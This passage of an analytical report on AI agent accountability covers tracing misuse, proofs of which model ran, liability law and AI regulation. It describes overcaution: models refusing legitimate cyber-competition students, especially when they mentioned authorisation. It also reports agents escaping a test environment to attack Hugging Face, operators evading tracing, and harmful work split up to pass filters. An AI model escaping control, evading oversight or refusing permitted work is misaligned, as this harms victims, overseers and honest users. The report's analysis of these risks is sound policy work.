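| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% |

The last column matters most to innocent users. If 10,000 conversations were active in the window, a rate of 1.5% would put about 150 of them on the list with the right one. Repeating the exercise with new properties would shorten the list, but, as with second checks on content, it helps much less if both rounds produce the same errors. A semantic match therefore justifies looking more closely at an account but is too weak to justify closing it. Chocron and colleagues want providers to review matches before acting and to set stricter thresholds when a mistake would do more damage.

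The figures may also somewhat overstate the method's accuracy. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more evidence, and the false-match rate for hacking comes from only 150 sessions. The conversations were synthetic, and nobody has yet tried the method on a provider's live logs. The results above also assume an operator who isn't trying to avoid tracing. Recovery was lower, in some cases much lower, when the operator was trying to avoid it.

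The protocol also assumes that the provider hosts the model, keeps the logs for long enough, and searches them honestly. Under zero data retention, the provider doesn't keep the content that the search needs. Honesty is hardest to assume when the agent is the provider's own, as it was at Hugging Face.

A successful search identifies only an account, which may belong to a reseller or to the victim of a stolen API key. The provider can at least cut off the account's access while investigators look for the person who used it.

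### Proving which model produced an output

Sometimes the dispute is about which model ran. Suppose the mailbox agent makes an expensive mistake and the deployer suspects that the provider quietly substituted a cheaper model. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) notes that the text a service returns doesn't identify the computation that produced it. The provider could sign a statement naming the model, but Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that this is just the word of the party under suspicion.

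A *zero-knowledge proof* would settle the question without revealing the model's secrets. The provider first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that ties it to one set of weights (the numbers the model learned in training). For each answer, it then proves that running those weights on the customer's input gives that output. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain that the provider turns the computation into equations and shows that it knows values that satisfy them all, without revealing those values.

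Anyone can check such a proof in seconds or less, but producing one is very slow. The equations use a kind of arithmetic that AI chips are not built for, and the proof must account for every intermediate value in the computation. For a model with 13 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones, one system took 803 seconds to prove a single pass over 2,048 tokens, or pieces of words. If each of the 1,900 actions in the security test had needed one such pass, the proofs would have taken nearly 18 days.

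Newer systems are faster. *Sable* (2026) needs 40 to 64 times less proving time per parameter and token, though part of the gain comes from better hardware. It doesn't hide the weights. Song's system lets the provider serve the model as usual and proves only a random sample of the computation in the background. It still needed 450 seconds of processor time for a response from a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. At the default settings, a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong and still pass. Song chose this threshold because the most likely forms of cheating, such as substituting a whole model, affect nearly all of the computation.

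Methods that need less computation give weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares a full proof for a 7-billion-parameter model, which took 388 seconds, with a method that records a commitment to the computation in 5.8 milliseconds. The faster method relies on an assumption about how models behave instead of on standard cryptography, and its proofs take up megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for the full proof. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports an overhead for the provider of less than 1% of a normal pass through the model. Providers can also run models on secure hardware that certifies the software, but customers have to trust the chipmaker.

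For now, full proofs take too much computation for routine use with the largest models. They also matter less for accountability than the other records, because in most incidents nobody disputes which model was involved. A proof that a particular model wrote the mailbox script wouldn't help anyone find the thief. Song's proofs also don't cover whether information from outside tools was true.

### Purpose, privacy and private machines

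The obvious objection is that a log records acts, not purposes. *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) argues that the identity systems now being built will let a website see who is requesting access, but not whether to grant it. This is a good argument against relying on identity to decide what to allow. It is less damaging if purpose is to be judged later, since a log can show whether an approval existed and where the files went, and it gives investigators a person to question. But a log can't settle every case. If an auditor with a genuine order kept a private copy of the files, the agent's log would still show nothing wrong.

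Logs are also sensitive. A complete record of the mailbox job could contain much of the mail, which would make the log as attractive to a thief as the server. A company can keep only fingerprints in the log and store the content separately under tighter control. But once it deletes the content, it can only use the fingerprints to check a copy that somebody else produces. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed logs can conflict with privacy rules that require companies to keep as little personal data as possible, but don't offer a worked-out solution. Ojewale and colleagues leave confidentiality out of their prototype.

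Flanagan raises a related worry about identifiers in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026), which asks what identifying agents means for the people they act for. If somebody's agent used the same identifier at a pharmacy, a bank and a law firm, those businesses could combine their records. Chocron and colleagues' protocol is better here because an agent reveals nothing about its owner in ordinary use and the provider searches only after an authorised request, though the provider still has to keep everybody's conversations in case one arrives.

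Open-weight models on private machines are the largest gap, because no provider logs their use, though the mail server still logs the export and the staff account that ordered it. Services could also demand signed credentials from every agent, whatever model it uses, which would make honest operators traceable. A thief with an employee's password would appear to be the employee, so investigators would have to rely on payments, network records and whoever bought the mail. But many serious attackers still use hosted models because they are more capable. The group behind the spying operation that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 used a hosted model.

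Finally, the organisation that keeps the log is often the one it would incriminate. A hash chain makes it hard to rewrite entries unnoticed, but it doesn't make a deployer record approvals or keep the log long enough to be useful. A company that expects trouble has a good reason to record very little, unless the law requires such records or their absence would hurt it in court.

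## The view that organisations should answer for harm whatever they knew

On this view, whoever builds or runs a model should answer for the harm it does, even if they neither foresaw nor intended that harm. A company that keeps few records would not be excused because it could truthfully say it didn't know what its agent was doing.

Holding organisations responsible whatever they knew can seem unfair, because people usually deserve blame only for what they could foresee or control. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that manufacturers and operators, who traditionally answer for what their machines do, cannot fairly be held responsible or liable for learning machines, because they cannot predict, even in principle, how those machines will behave. Society could either stop using such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap. The Stanford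 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* presents the argument as a matter of degree: the less people can control or intervene in what a technology does, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible for it.

One reply is that the operator knows the machine is unpredictable. A company that gives an agent a code runner and internet access can't tell which mistakes the agent will make, but it knows that agents sometimes make serious ones, and it runs the agent anyway. The company can have a duty in making that decision. The owner of a guard dog can't predict whom it will bite, but is still at fault for leaving the gate open. This reply works well if the general kind of harm was foreseeable, but is weaker if nobody had thought of it, which is closer to what worried Matthias.

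Another reply is that a victim can be compensated even if nobody is to blame. When a delivery firm's driver runs a red light, the firm pays for the damage, though nobody thinks worse of its owner. Blame may require foresight, but compensation only requires a good reason to move the loss from the victim to somebody else, for example that the firm profited from the risk or could most easily have reduced it.

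An AI agent starts with no freedom of its own. A person or organisation gives it an account, tools and permission to use them, and can agree beforehand to answer for the result. In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan notes that corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have all had legal personality, but have acted through human officeholders who could be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced. AI agents act without legal status, and sometimes without any identifiable person in the responsible position. Rajagopalan concludes that making agents legal persons is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that the real problem is enforcement.

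### Intent in law

Many legal rules depend on what somebody knew or meant. Killing someone on purpose is murder, while killing someone through carelessness is a lesser crime or no crime at all. In the United States, a politician who sues for defamation has to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was. Such rules protect people who make honest mistakes.

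Ayres and Balkin (2024) point out in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that current AI programs don't have intentions in the way people do. If liability requires an intention, a company could escape it by having a program do the work.

Ayres and Balkin propose objective standards, which depend on what a reasonable person would have done or foreseen instead of what anyone actually knew or intended. Courts already apply such standards to people. Ayres and Balkin treat an AI program as something that acts on a person's behalf and creates risks without intending them. The people who design, deploy and use the program have to take reasonable care, and they are liable instead of the program if they don't. In defamation cases, Ayres and Balkin would compare the program to a badly designed product instead of a reckless journalist, because a program has no freedom of speech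 to protect.

Ayres and Balkin's approach avoids having to decide whether a model has purposes of its own. But it also ignores the difference between an agent that strays into a stranger's server by mistake and one that recognises the server is off limits and continues. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) would let courts consider that difference. They draw on experiments in which agents persisted in their goals and formed new strategies, and propose factors for when a court should treat an AI's conduct as intentional under a particular legal rule. Like Ayres and Balkin, they don't want to make AI a legal person. But a court would need evidence of what was going on inside the model, and some of that evidence would be the model's own account. Ayres and Balkin's approach seems easier to apply, because a court can examine what the company did.

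A lawsuit in California may show how much this matters. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face. Two months later, the legal nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued, arguing that OpenAI is responsible for its agents' conduct (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the claim rests on a computer crime law that covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a system or causes somebody else to.

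If OpenAI argues that its agents did the hacking, the nonprofit's answer is section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code. Since 1 January 2026, this section has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and the section doesn't prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. That may be why the complaint also alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state sued over the same attack in November, and that OpenAI said the state appeared to be singling it out.

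### One attack under three liability rules

OpenAI both made and ran those agents. The choice of liability rule matters more when different companies do the two jobs. Suppose a shipping company (the deployer) tests its own server for weaknesses using an agent built on another company's model (the provider). The agent follows an out-of-date address to a server that now belongs to a dental practice, breaks in and destroys the appointment records, costing the practice $200,000.

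Under *negligence*, the practice has to show that the shipping company failed to take reasonable care and so caused the loss. It doesn't have to show that the company knew what was happening, only that a reasonable company would have guarded against it. American courts sometimes use a test from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand about a barge that broke loose. In a modern version, skipping a precaution is negligent if

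$$B < (p_0 - p_1)\,L$$

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the probabilities of the harm without it and with it, and *L* is the loss. Say that a network rule confining the agent to the company's own addresses costs $500 per test and cuts the chance of such an attack from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. It then prevents an expected loss of $1,980, so the company was negligent if it didn't use the rule. But if it did use the rule and the agent got around it through an unknown flaw, the company was probably careful enough, and the practice bears the whole loss.

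The practice would find it harder to win against the provider. It would have to show that a reasonable provider would have trained or tested the model differently, and most of the evidence is in the provider's files. Courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, so the practice might first have to argue that destroyed records count as damaged property.

Under *strict liability*, taking care is no defence. Whoever carries on an unusually dangerous activity, such as blasting with explosives, pays for the harm it causes. If courts treated hacking agents the same way, the shipping company would owe $200,000 even with the network rule in place. Strict liability also applies to defective products, so it could reach the provider. The practice would still have to prove a defect, perhaps by showing that the model strayed outside its tasks more often than customers could reasonably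 expect. To decide whether a product is defective, American courts often ask whether a safer design was available, which raises many of the same questions as reasonable care.

Strict liability for the activity also gives the company a reason to consider how often it runs the agent. Even with the network rule in place, each test carries an expected loss to strangers of $20 (1 in 10,000 times $200,000). A company that is liable only for negligence can ignore that $20, however many tests it runs. Under strict liability, it pays an average of $20 per test, so it has a reason to skip tests that are barely worth doing.

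*Vicarious liability* is the rule that makes an employer pay for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. If the shipping company had sent a human tester who carelessly broke into the wrong server, the practice could sue the company. It would have to prove that the tester was at fault, but not that any manager was.

An AI agent can't owe anyone a legal duty, so it can't be at fault in the sense that an employee can. A court could instead apply an objective standard and ask whether a competent human tester would have checked who owned the address. If so, the company pays, just as it would have for an employee. Without such a standard, a company could reduce its liability by replacing its staff with software.

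It is less clear who the employer is. The shipping company gave the instructions, but the provider shaped the agent's behaviour and can change it for every customer at once. Employers can sometimes escape liability when an employee abandons the job to do something unrelated, and a company might argue that its agent did the same. In California, section 1714.46 seems to rule out at least the simplest version of that argument.

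Vicarious liability seems the best fit for ordinary deployers, because the victim doesn't need to reconstruct the company's internal decisions and the company gains nothing by knowing less. Strict liability makes more sense for agents that people run specifically to break into computers, because serious harm to strangers is a normal risk of that work. Negligence leaves too many losses with victims who can't see the evidence, though it may be the fairest rule for a provider that never learned of the task.

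### What the law requires now

Most of the recent AI laws don't make companies pay for harm they knew nothing about. They mainly require companies to assess risks, keep records and report incidents, so that they know more.

| Law or guidance | Main duties | Date |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models with systemic risk | Assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents | Applied from 2 August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
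| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | Logs, human oversight, incident reports | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Compensation for defective products, including software | Products sold after 9 December 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Published safety framework, incident reports | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety framework, incident reports | 1 January 2027 |
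| US guidance on misuse of dual-use models (NIST AI 800-1) | None, as it is voluntary | Still a draft |

The later dates for high-risk systems come from an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the regulation also gives a larger role to the AI Office, which enforces parts of the Act. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the December 2027 date applies to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring staff and judging people's credit. Mondaq gives August 2028 as the date for AI built into other regulated products, such as medical devices.

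Under the Act, a high-risk system must record events automatically, and the provider and the deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. Deployers must also follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, and report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities. The provider must normally make its own report within 15 days, or sooner if somebody has died. These duties would help an investigator a great deal, but they probably wouldn't help the dental practice, because testing a shipping company's server isn't one of the listed uses.

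The duties for the most capable general-purpose models already apply. In October, the AI Office sent questions to OpenAI, about the Hugging Face attack, and to Anthropic, whose Claude model had broken into three organisations during testing. The Office had already found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The European Commission is now preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or January and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Publicly, the Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

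The Act's exemption for research is an obstacle, because both companies were testing models when the attacks happened. The Commission might argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research, but legal experts doubt that the Act requires this. If the experts are right, the Act's duties are weakest during testing, when a company knows least about its model.

The Product Liability Directive comes closer to holding companies liable regardless of what they knew. It counts software, including AI, as a product, and people can claim compensation for harm from a defect without proving that the maker was careless. If a defendant fails to disclose court-ordered evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that one is likely but the case is too technically complex for them to prove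 it.

But the directive has large gaps. Only individuals can claim, and they can't claim for property or data used for professional purposes, so the dental practice would get nothing. A patient injured because the records were gone might have a claim. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A maker can generally avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. When the harm was unforeseeable, that defence leaves the victim in the responsibility gap Matthias described.

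The American state laws target catastrophes. The main duties in California's SB 53 apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using an enormous amount of computation. They must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. New York's law is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report. An attack on one dental practice would be far too small to count as a catastrophe under either law.

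California added to its rules in 2026 with a bill that requires the state to set up a registry of AI auditors by 2029, but neither that bill nor another signed with it requires developers to build in a "kill switch", as the privacy association IAPP notes.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is the second draft of guidance on how developers should identify, measure and reduce the risk of misuse. NIST, the federal standards agency that housed the institute, describes the practices as voluntary. The consultation closed in March 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* lists no final version. A judge may still use voluntary guidance to decide what a reasonable developer would have done, but a draft that has been pending since early 2025 is weaker evidence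 than final guidance.

### The proposals of autumn 2026

Two proposals from Anthropic would make federal law require outside checks. The first was a confidential draft bill that Politico published on 16 October. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine the laboratories' models. The evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. A laboratory could pay its own evaluator if the payment didn't depend on the result.

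To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court that there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The bill would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports.

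Safety advocates said this was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objected that the evaluators could certify themselves, without a licence or set standards. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. This is a serious weakness, because an outside evaluator is supposed to find problems that the company might prefer not to know about.

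Hashim also thought the bill would make dangerous models harder to stop. The court would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft didn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. But Hashim thought the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some respects, including security and what to do when a model escapes containment.

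Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, admitted that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He also said the draft didn't include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that a bill you circulate should be understood as what you are asking for.

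The FRONTIER Act has a similar problem with state laws. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it grew out of a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have restricted state rules for three years. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called that draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought that, as written, it would do more harm than good because it would override state laws.

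The second proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), came from Anthropic's chief executive on 30 November. It set out five principles for legislation, including risk assessment, outside testing and evaluators embedded in the companies. Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that a company would assess the risks every time it began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models, and the government could block a model through a defined administrative process.

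This is stronger than the October draft, which had no licences for evaluators and left every decision to block a model to a court. It would also cover models in internal use, including agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face, whereas EU law may exempt such models as research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but not far enough. Lifland mainly disagrees with Amodei about how much AI development has to slow down and whether that requires an international agreement.

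Assessment and testing are most useful for the largest harms, where liability works badly. A company can't pay out more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it little extra reason to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt it many times over. But after the attack, the dental practice would need compensation, which a risk assessment can't provide.

### Whether liability would make companies look

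The main argument for holding companies liable whatever they knew is that they can choose how much to know. Suppose a provider's agents do $10 million of harm to strangers each year, and monitoring that costs $1 million would prevent 40% of it. If the provider is liable only for harm it knew about, it pays nothing as long as it doesn't monitor. Monitoring would cost it $1 million and might also make it liable for some of the remaining harm. If it is liable for all the harm whatever it knew, monitoring reduces its total costs from $10 million to $7 million ($1 million for the monitoring and $6 million for the remaining harm), so it has a good reason to monitor.

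A negligence rule could have the same effect if courts knew that the monitoring existed and was worth its cost. But the provider knows far more about this than a judge does. Under strict liability, the court only has to establish the harm and what caused it.

The argument fails if the provider cannot see what its model is being used for, as with Anthropic's models at the US Department of Defense. Making such a provider pay for harm would work like compulsory insurance. Victims would get compensation and prices would rise, but the amount of harm might not fall. The provider might also insist on seeing everything its customers do, which would reduce their privacy. Holding the deployer liable would make more sense, since the deployer chooses the task and can watch the agent.

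Making a provider pay for every crime its users commit is also hard to justify. The provider could have prevented the mailbox theft only by refusing honest administrators too. The case for liability regardless of knowledge is much stronger for an agent's own mistakes than for a user's deliberate misuse. The situation is different when a provider has learned something about a user. The lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada, for example, concern what OpenAI did after it flagged an account.

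Liability can also discourage companies from admitting what went wrong. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July. By December, it faced two lawsuits and a possible EU investigation. Another company might decide to investigate less thoroughly or write less down. Mandatory incident reports help, provided that the penalty for hiding an incident is larger than what the company would lose by admitting it. Courts or legislators could also reduce the penalties for companies that report promptly, while still making them compensate the victim in full.

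Large companies could bear this liability more easily than small ones. A $200,000 judgement would be trivial for OpenAI but could close a small software company. Insurance would spread the risk, though insurers have little experience of AI agents and might charge small firms a great deal. Exempting small firms from liability would leave their victims without compensation, so requiring those firms to carry insurance seems better.

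Finally, provider liability could push people towards open-weight models. If it makes hosted models more expensive or more restrictive, some users will run an open model where no provider can monitor them, as Hugging Face did for its investigation. The size of this effect would depend on who is liable. If only providers pay, a company can avoid the extra cost by switching to an open model whose maker is abroad or legally exempt. If deployers answer for their agents whichever model they use, switching doesn't reduce their liability, and the shipping company would owe the dental practice the same $200,000.

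## Whether purpose can be read from text and code

Liability gives a provider a reason to prevent misuse, but the provider can do so only if it can tell a criminal's request from other people's. That depends largely on how well a careful reader, human or machine, can work out from text and code what somebody wants them for. A famous theorem limits how well anyone can predict what a program will do, but people can usually work around that limit. Purpose is harder to determine because it may leave no trace in the program.

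### What a program will do

In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice published a much broader result about programs' behaviour, meaning what they output for each input. Rice's theorem states that if some programs have a particular property of behaviour and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the program's text, such as its length, which anyone can check.

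The mailbox example shows why. Suppose somebody sells a checker that reads any program and always correctly reports whether it will ever export a mailbox. Now take any other program, P, and write a new program with two steps:

1. Run P in a sealed environment, with no access to the mail server, until it stops.
2. Export one mailbox.

The new program exports a mailbox if and only if P stops, so the checker's result would show whether P stops. Since P could be any program, the checker would solve the problem that Turing proved unsolvable, so it can't exist. The same argument works for deleting a file, sending a password or almost anything else a program might do. It also applies to a language model that reads code, because the model is a program too.

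However, the theorem rules out only a checker that handles every program, always finishes and never makes a mistake. Useful checkers give up at least one of these properties. One might answer "unknown" when a program is too complicated. Another might flag every program that contains the export command or could fetch further code, which causes some false alarms, for example when the command is in a branch that never runs. A company can require its staff to write scripts in a restricted language in which every loop has a fixed limit. Or it can ask the author for a mathematical proof that the program is safe, since a computer can check a proof even when no general method exists for finding one.

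A competent reader can see what the mailbox script does, because it goes through a finite list once and issues one command per name. If in doubt, the reader can run it on a test server, though some malicious programs check the date or the machine's name and do nothing harmful during tests.

It is harder to tell what a program is for when it downloads its instructions while running, because those instructions aren't in the code and the server's owner can change them. A reader can still see that the program will run whatever it receives, and that may be enough reason to block it.

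### What a program is for

The administrator, the auditor and the thief all submit the same mailbox script, so even a perfect analyser that listed all its effects would produce the same list for each of them. The purpose is a fact about the person who asked, and the file doesn't contain it, so no procedure that reads only the file can tell the three apart, however much computing power it has.

Real requests are rarely identical, so what matters is how far their wording changes the odds. Bayes' rule gives the answer. If *M* means that the user is malicious, *B* that the user is benign, and *t* is the text of the request, then

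$$\frac{P(M\mid t)}{P(B\mid t)}=\frac{P(M)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(t\mid M)}{P(t\mid B)}$$

The left side is the odds that the user is malicious after someone has read the text. The right side is the odds before reading, multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more likely a malicious user is to send that text than a benign one. If both are equally likely to send it, the ratio is 1 and reading the text doesn't change the odds.

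Suppose 100,000 people ask a model for help with Exchange and 100 of them are thieves, so the odds that a given user is a thief are 1 to 999. If 2% of the thieves and 2% of the honest users ask for the mailbox script, the provider receives the request from 2 thieves and 1,998 honest people, and the odds are still 1 to 999. The provider knows exactly what these people want the script to do, but it has no new evidence about which of them are thieves.

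Now suppose 4% of thieves and 2% of honest users ask for a version that shows no progress messages. Those requests would come from 4 thieves and 1,998 honest users. The chance that a given sender is a thief has doubled, but only from 0.1% to 0.2%. It would take about ten independent clues of this strength to bring the odds to even, and clues in a single request are seldom independent. Someone who dislikes progress messages may also want fewer log entries, whether or not they are a thief, so the second clue adds less than another doubling.

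Facts from outside the request can be much stronger evidence. Suppose the company finds no ticket or legal order for the export, which is true for 90% of thieves but only 1% of honest users, who forgot the paperwork. The likelihood ratio is 90, and the odds of theft go from 1 to 999 to about 1 to 11. If the mail server's records then show the files going to an unknown machine abroad, which happens with 90% of thieves and one honest user in 1,000, the ratio for that fact is 900. Together, the two facts raise the odds of theft to about 81 to 1, assuming they are independent within each group, but the provider typically has neither.

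The ratios also change as people learn which wordings raise suspicion. A thief who finds out that providers watch for silent scripts will ask for the ordinary version. Anthropic similarly reports in its September threat report that, in biology, openly malicious users are often not very sophisticated, while more capable ones make their work look beneficial.

A model may also have learned a ratio of malicious to legitimate requests that is wrong for the people it serves. In Campbell and colleagues' study of students at a cyber defence competition, every request was legitimate. Among requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", models refused 50.0% of those that mentioned authorisation and 28.7% of the rest. Treating a claim of authorisation as a warning sign might make sense where most users are attackers, but at this competition it blocked only honest people.

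### The argument that safety is not a property of a model

In the 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion without the mathematics. They argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. An attacker can leave the incriminating context out of the request. They compare trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer that nobody can use for anything bad.

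Phishing is their best-known example, but disinformation may be a better one. They cite research finding that true but misleading posts did about 50 times as much as false ones to increase vaccine hesitancy. A model that never wrote a false sentence could still help a propagandist, who could ask it for accurate news summaries and add misleading context afterwards. Homework is a more everyday case, since the model lacks the information to determine whether the essay it is writing is an assignment.

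Narayanan and Kapoor developed the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. A phishing campaign might involve finding employees who have posted personal details online, writing to them, and then using the passwords they give away. The attacker's software holds the plan that connects these steps, and the model receives only the step it has to do. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a model could infer a user's intent better if it had extensive access to their personal information. But they think this would make people less safe, because attackers could steal the information and because it breaks the security principle of giving each part of a system only the access it needs.

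That is a good objection to giving the model the facts, but a weaker one to checking them elsewhere. The company's mail server could require a valid ticket before starting an export, without the model needing to see it.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want the main defences placed where people use the outputs. For phishing, these are e-mail scanners and lists of known malicious sites. For biology, they favour screening purchases of the materials an attacker would need. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they also propose using AI to test the security of schools, hospitals and power grids. They argue that restricting the best models gains a few months at most before open-weight models catch up. They admit, though, that restrictions might help in the short run and that the transition won't be smooth.

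Narayanan and Kapoor's position also complicates liability. If safety were a property of the model, a developer could guarantee it and pay when the guarantee failed. Without such a guarantee, they say, it is unclear how to divide responsibility for misuse. They think developers are morally obliged to bear some of the cost, and suggest requiring anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse.

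The argument is very strong when the likelihood ratio is close to 1, as with a note about a deadline. It is less convincing as a general claim about where defences belong, because a provider doesn't need to know the purpose of a request if the answer is too dangerous to give anyone. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor played down this risk in biology, arguing that the information was already on the internet and the hard parts were physical. By 2026, Anthropic could no longer rule out that its newest models would meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biological research, and it gave Fable 5 stronger safeguards as a precaution. If the danger is real, refusing some honest biologists may be justified, much as Narayanan and Kapoor think it is with nude images.

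### Requests that give their purpose away

The argument also assumes that attackers hide their aims, and many don't. In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) found 14,727 questions about digital security and privacy in a public collection of chatbot conversations. They read 450 of them closely and classed 31, or 6.9%, as harmful or offensive. One user asked how to gather information about a contact without the contact noticing. A stalker is much more likely to ask this than a system administrator is, so the question's likelihood ratio is well above 1.

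The 6.9% doesn't show how common such requests are, because the researchers took 50 questions from each of nine topics, regardless of how rare the topic was. They had also removed conversations that the collection's filters flagged as toxic. They had only the text, so they judged whether a question was harmful by what it asked. Their examples include someone who wanted to open a private browsing window that an employer had disabled, which might break the rules but is hardly sinister.

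Other questions were hard to classify. One person asked for help building a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, "for educational purposes". Another told the model to act as a security consultant and list 100 ways to attack a web browser, saying the aim was to fix them. Kim and colleagues conclude that attackers' and defenders' questions can look alike, and that developers should measure harmful help and unnecessary refusals together.

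Graders can disagree even about the harm in an answer. In the study, three leading models graded the same answers from Llama 4, an open-weight model, to questions about getting round a platform's restrictions. Gemini 3.1 found ethical failures in 3 of 10 runs, GPT 5.5 in 5 and Claude 4.7 in 1.

Anthropic's threat report contains clearer cases. One account in Kenya ordered political posts in batches of exactly 50 and told Claude to make them look like spontaneous comments from the public. A procurement manager in Moscow asked for supplier lists, tender documents and requests for price quotes, and Anthropic notes that each looked mundane. But the manager also had Claude write briefings that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. Both users had to describe the deceptive part of their work because they needed help with it.

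Models can often refuse openly malicious requests. In one report, Anthropic found that Claude refused nine in ten of those from an Iranian developer of surveillance software. But the cases in the report probably make purpose look easier to read than it is, because they include only users whom Anthropic caught.

People can also divide harmful work into parts that each look harmless. Theorists have proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some harmful requests will get past any efficient filter.

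### Answers that are safe whoever is asking

If a provider often can't tell what a request is for, it can try to give an answer that would be acceptable for either kind of user. This is the idea behind OpenAI's safe completions, and it is probably the best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, because it doesn't depend on guessing who is asking.

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied how people react to such answers. They wrote neutral requests and paired each with a benign and a malicious motive. A request for classic jokes, for instance, might come from somebody compiling a light-hearted book or from somebody looking for material to offend a particular group. The 480 participants took on these motives and rated answers ranging from a flat refusal to full help. The motive made almost no difference to their ratings. A partial answer, with general information but no usable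 detail, reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that developers should work on writing better refusals instead of detecting intent. That is sensible for keeping users happy, but the study measured only what people thought of the answers. Participants liked full help best even when they were playing someone malicious, so their approval is weak evidence of safety. The partial answers were also deliberately vague, with no mention that anything was missing, so an honest user might not know to look elsewhere.

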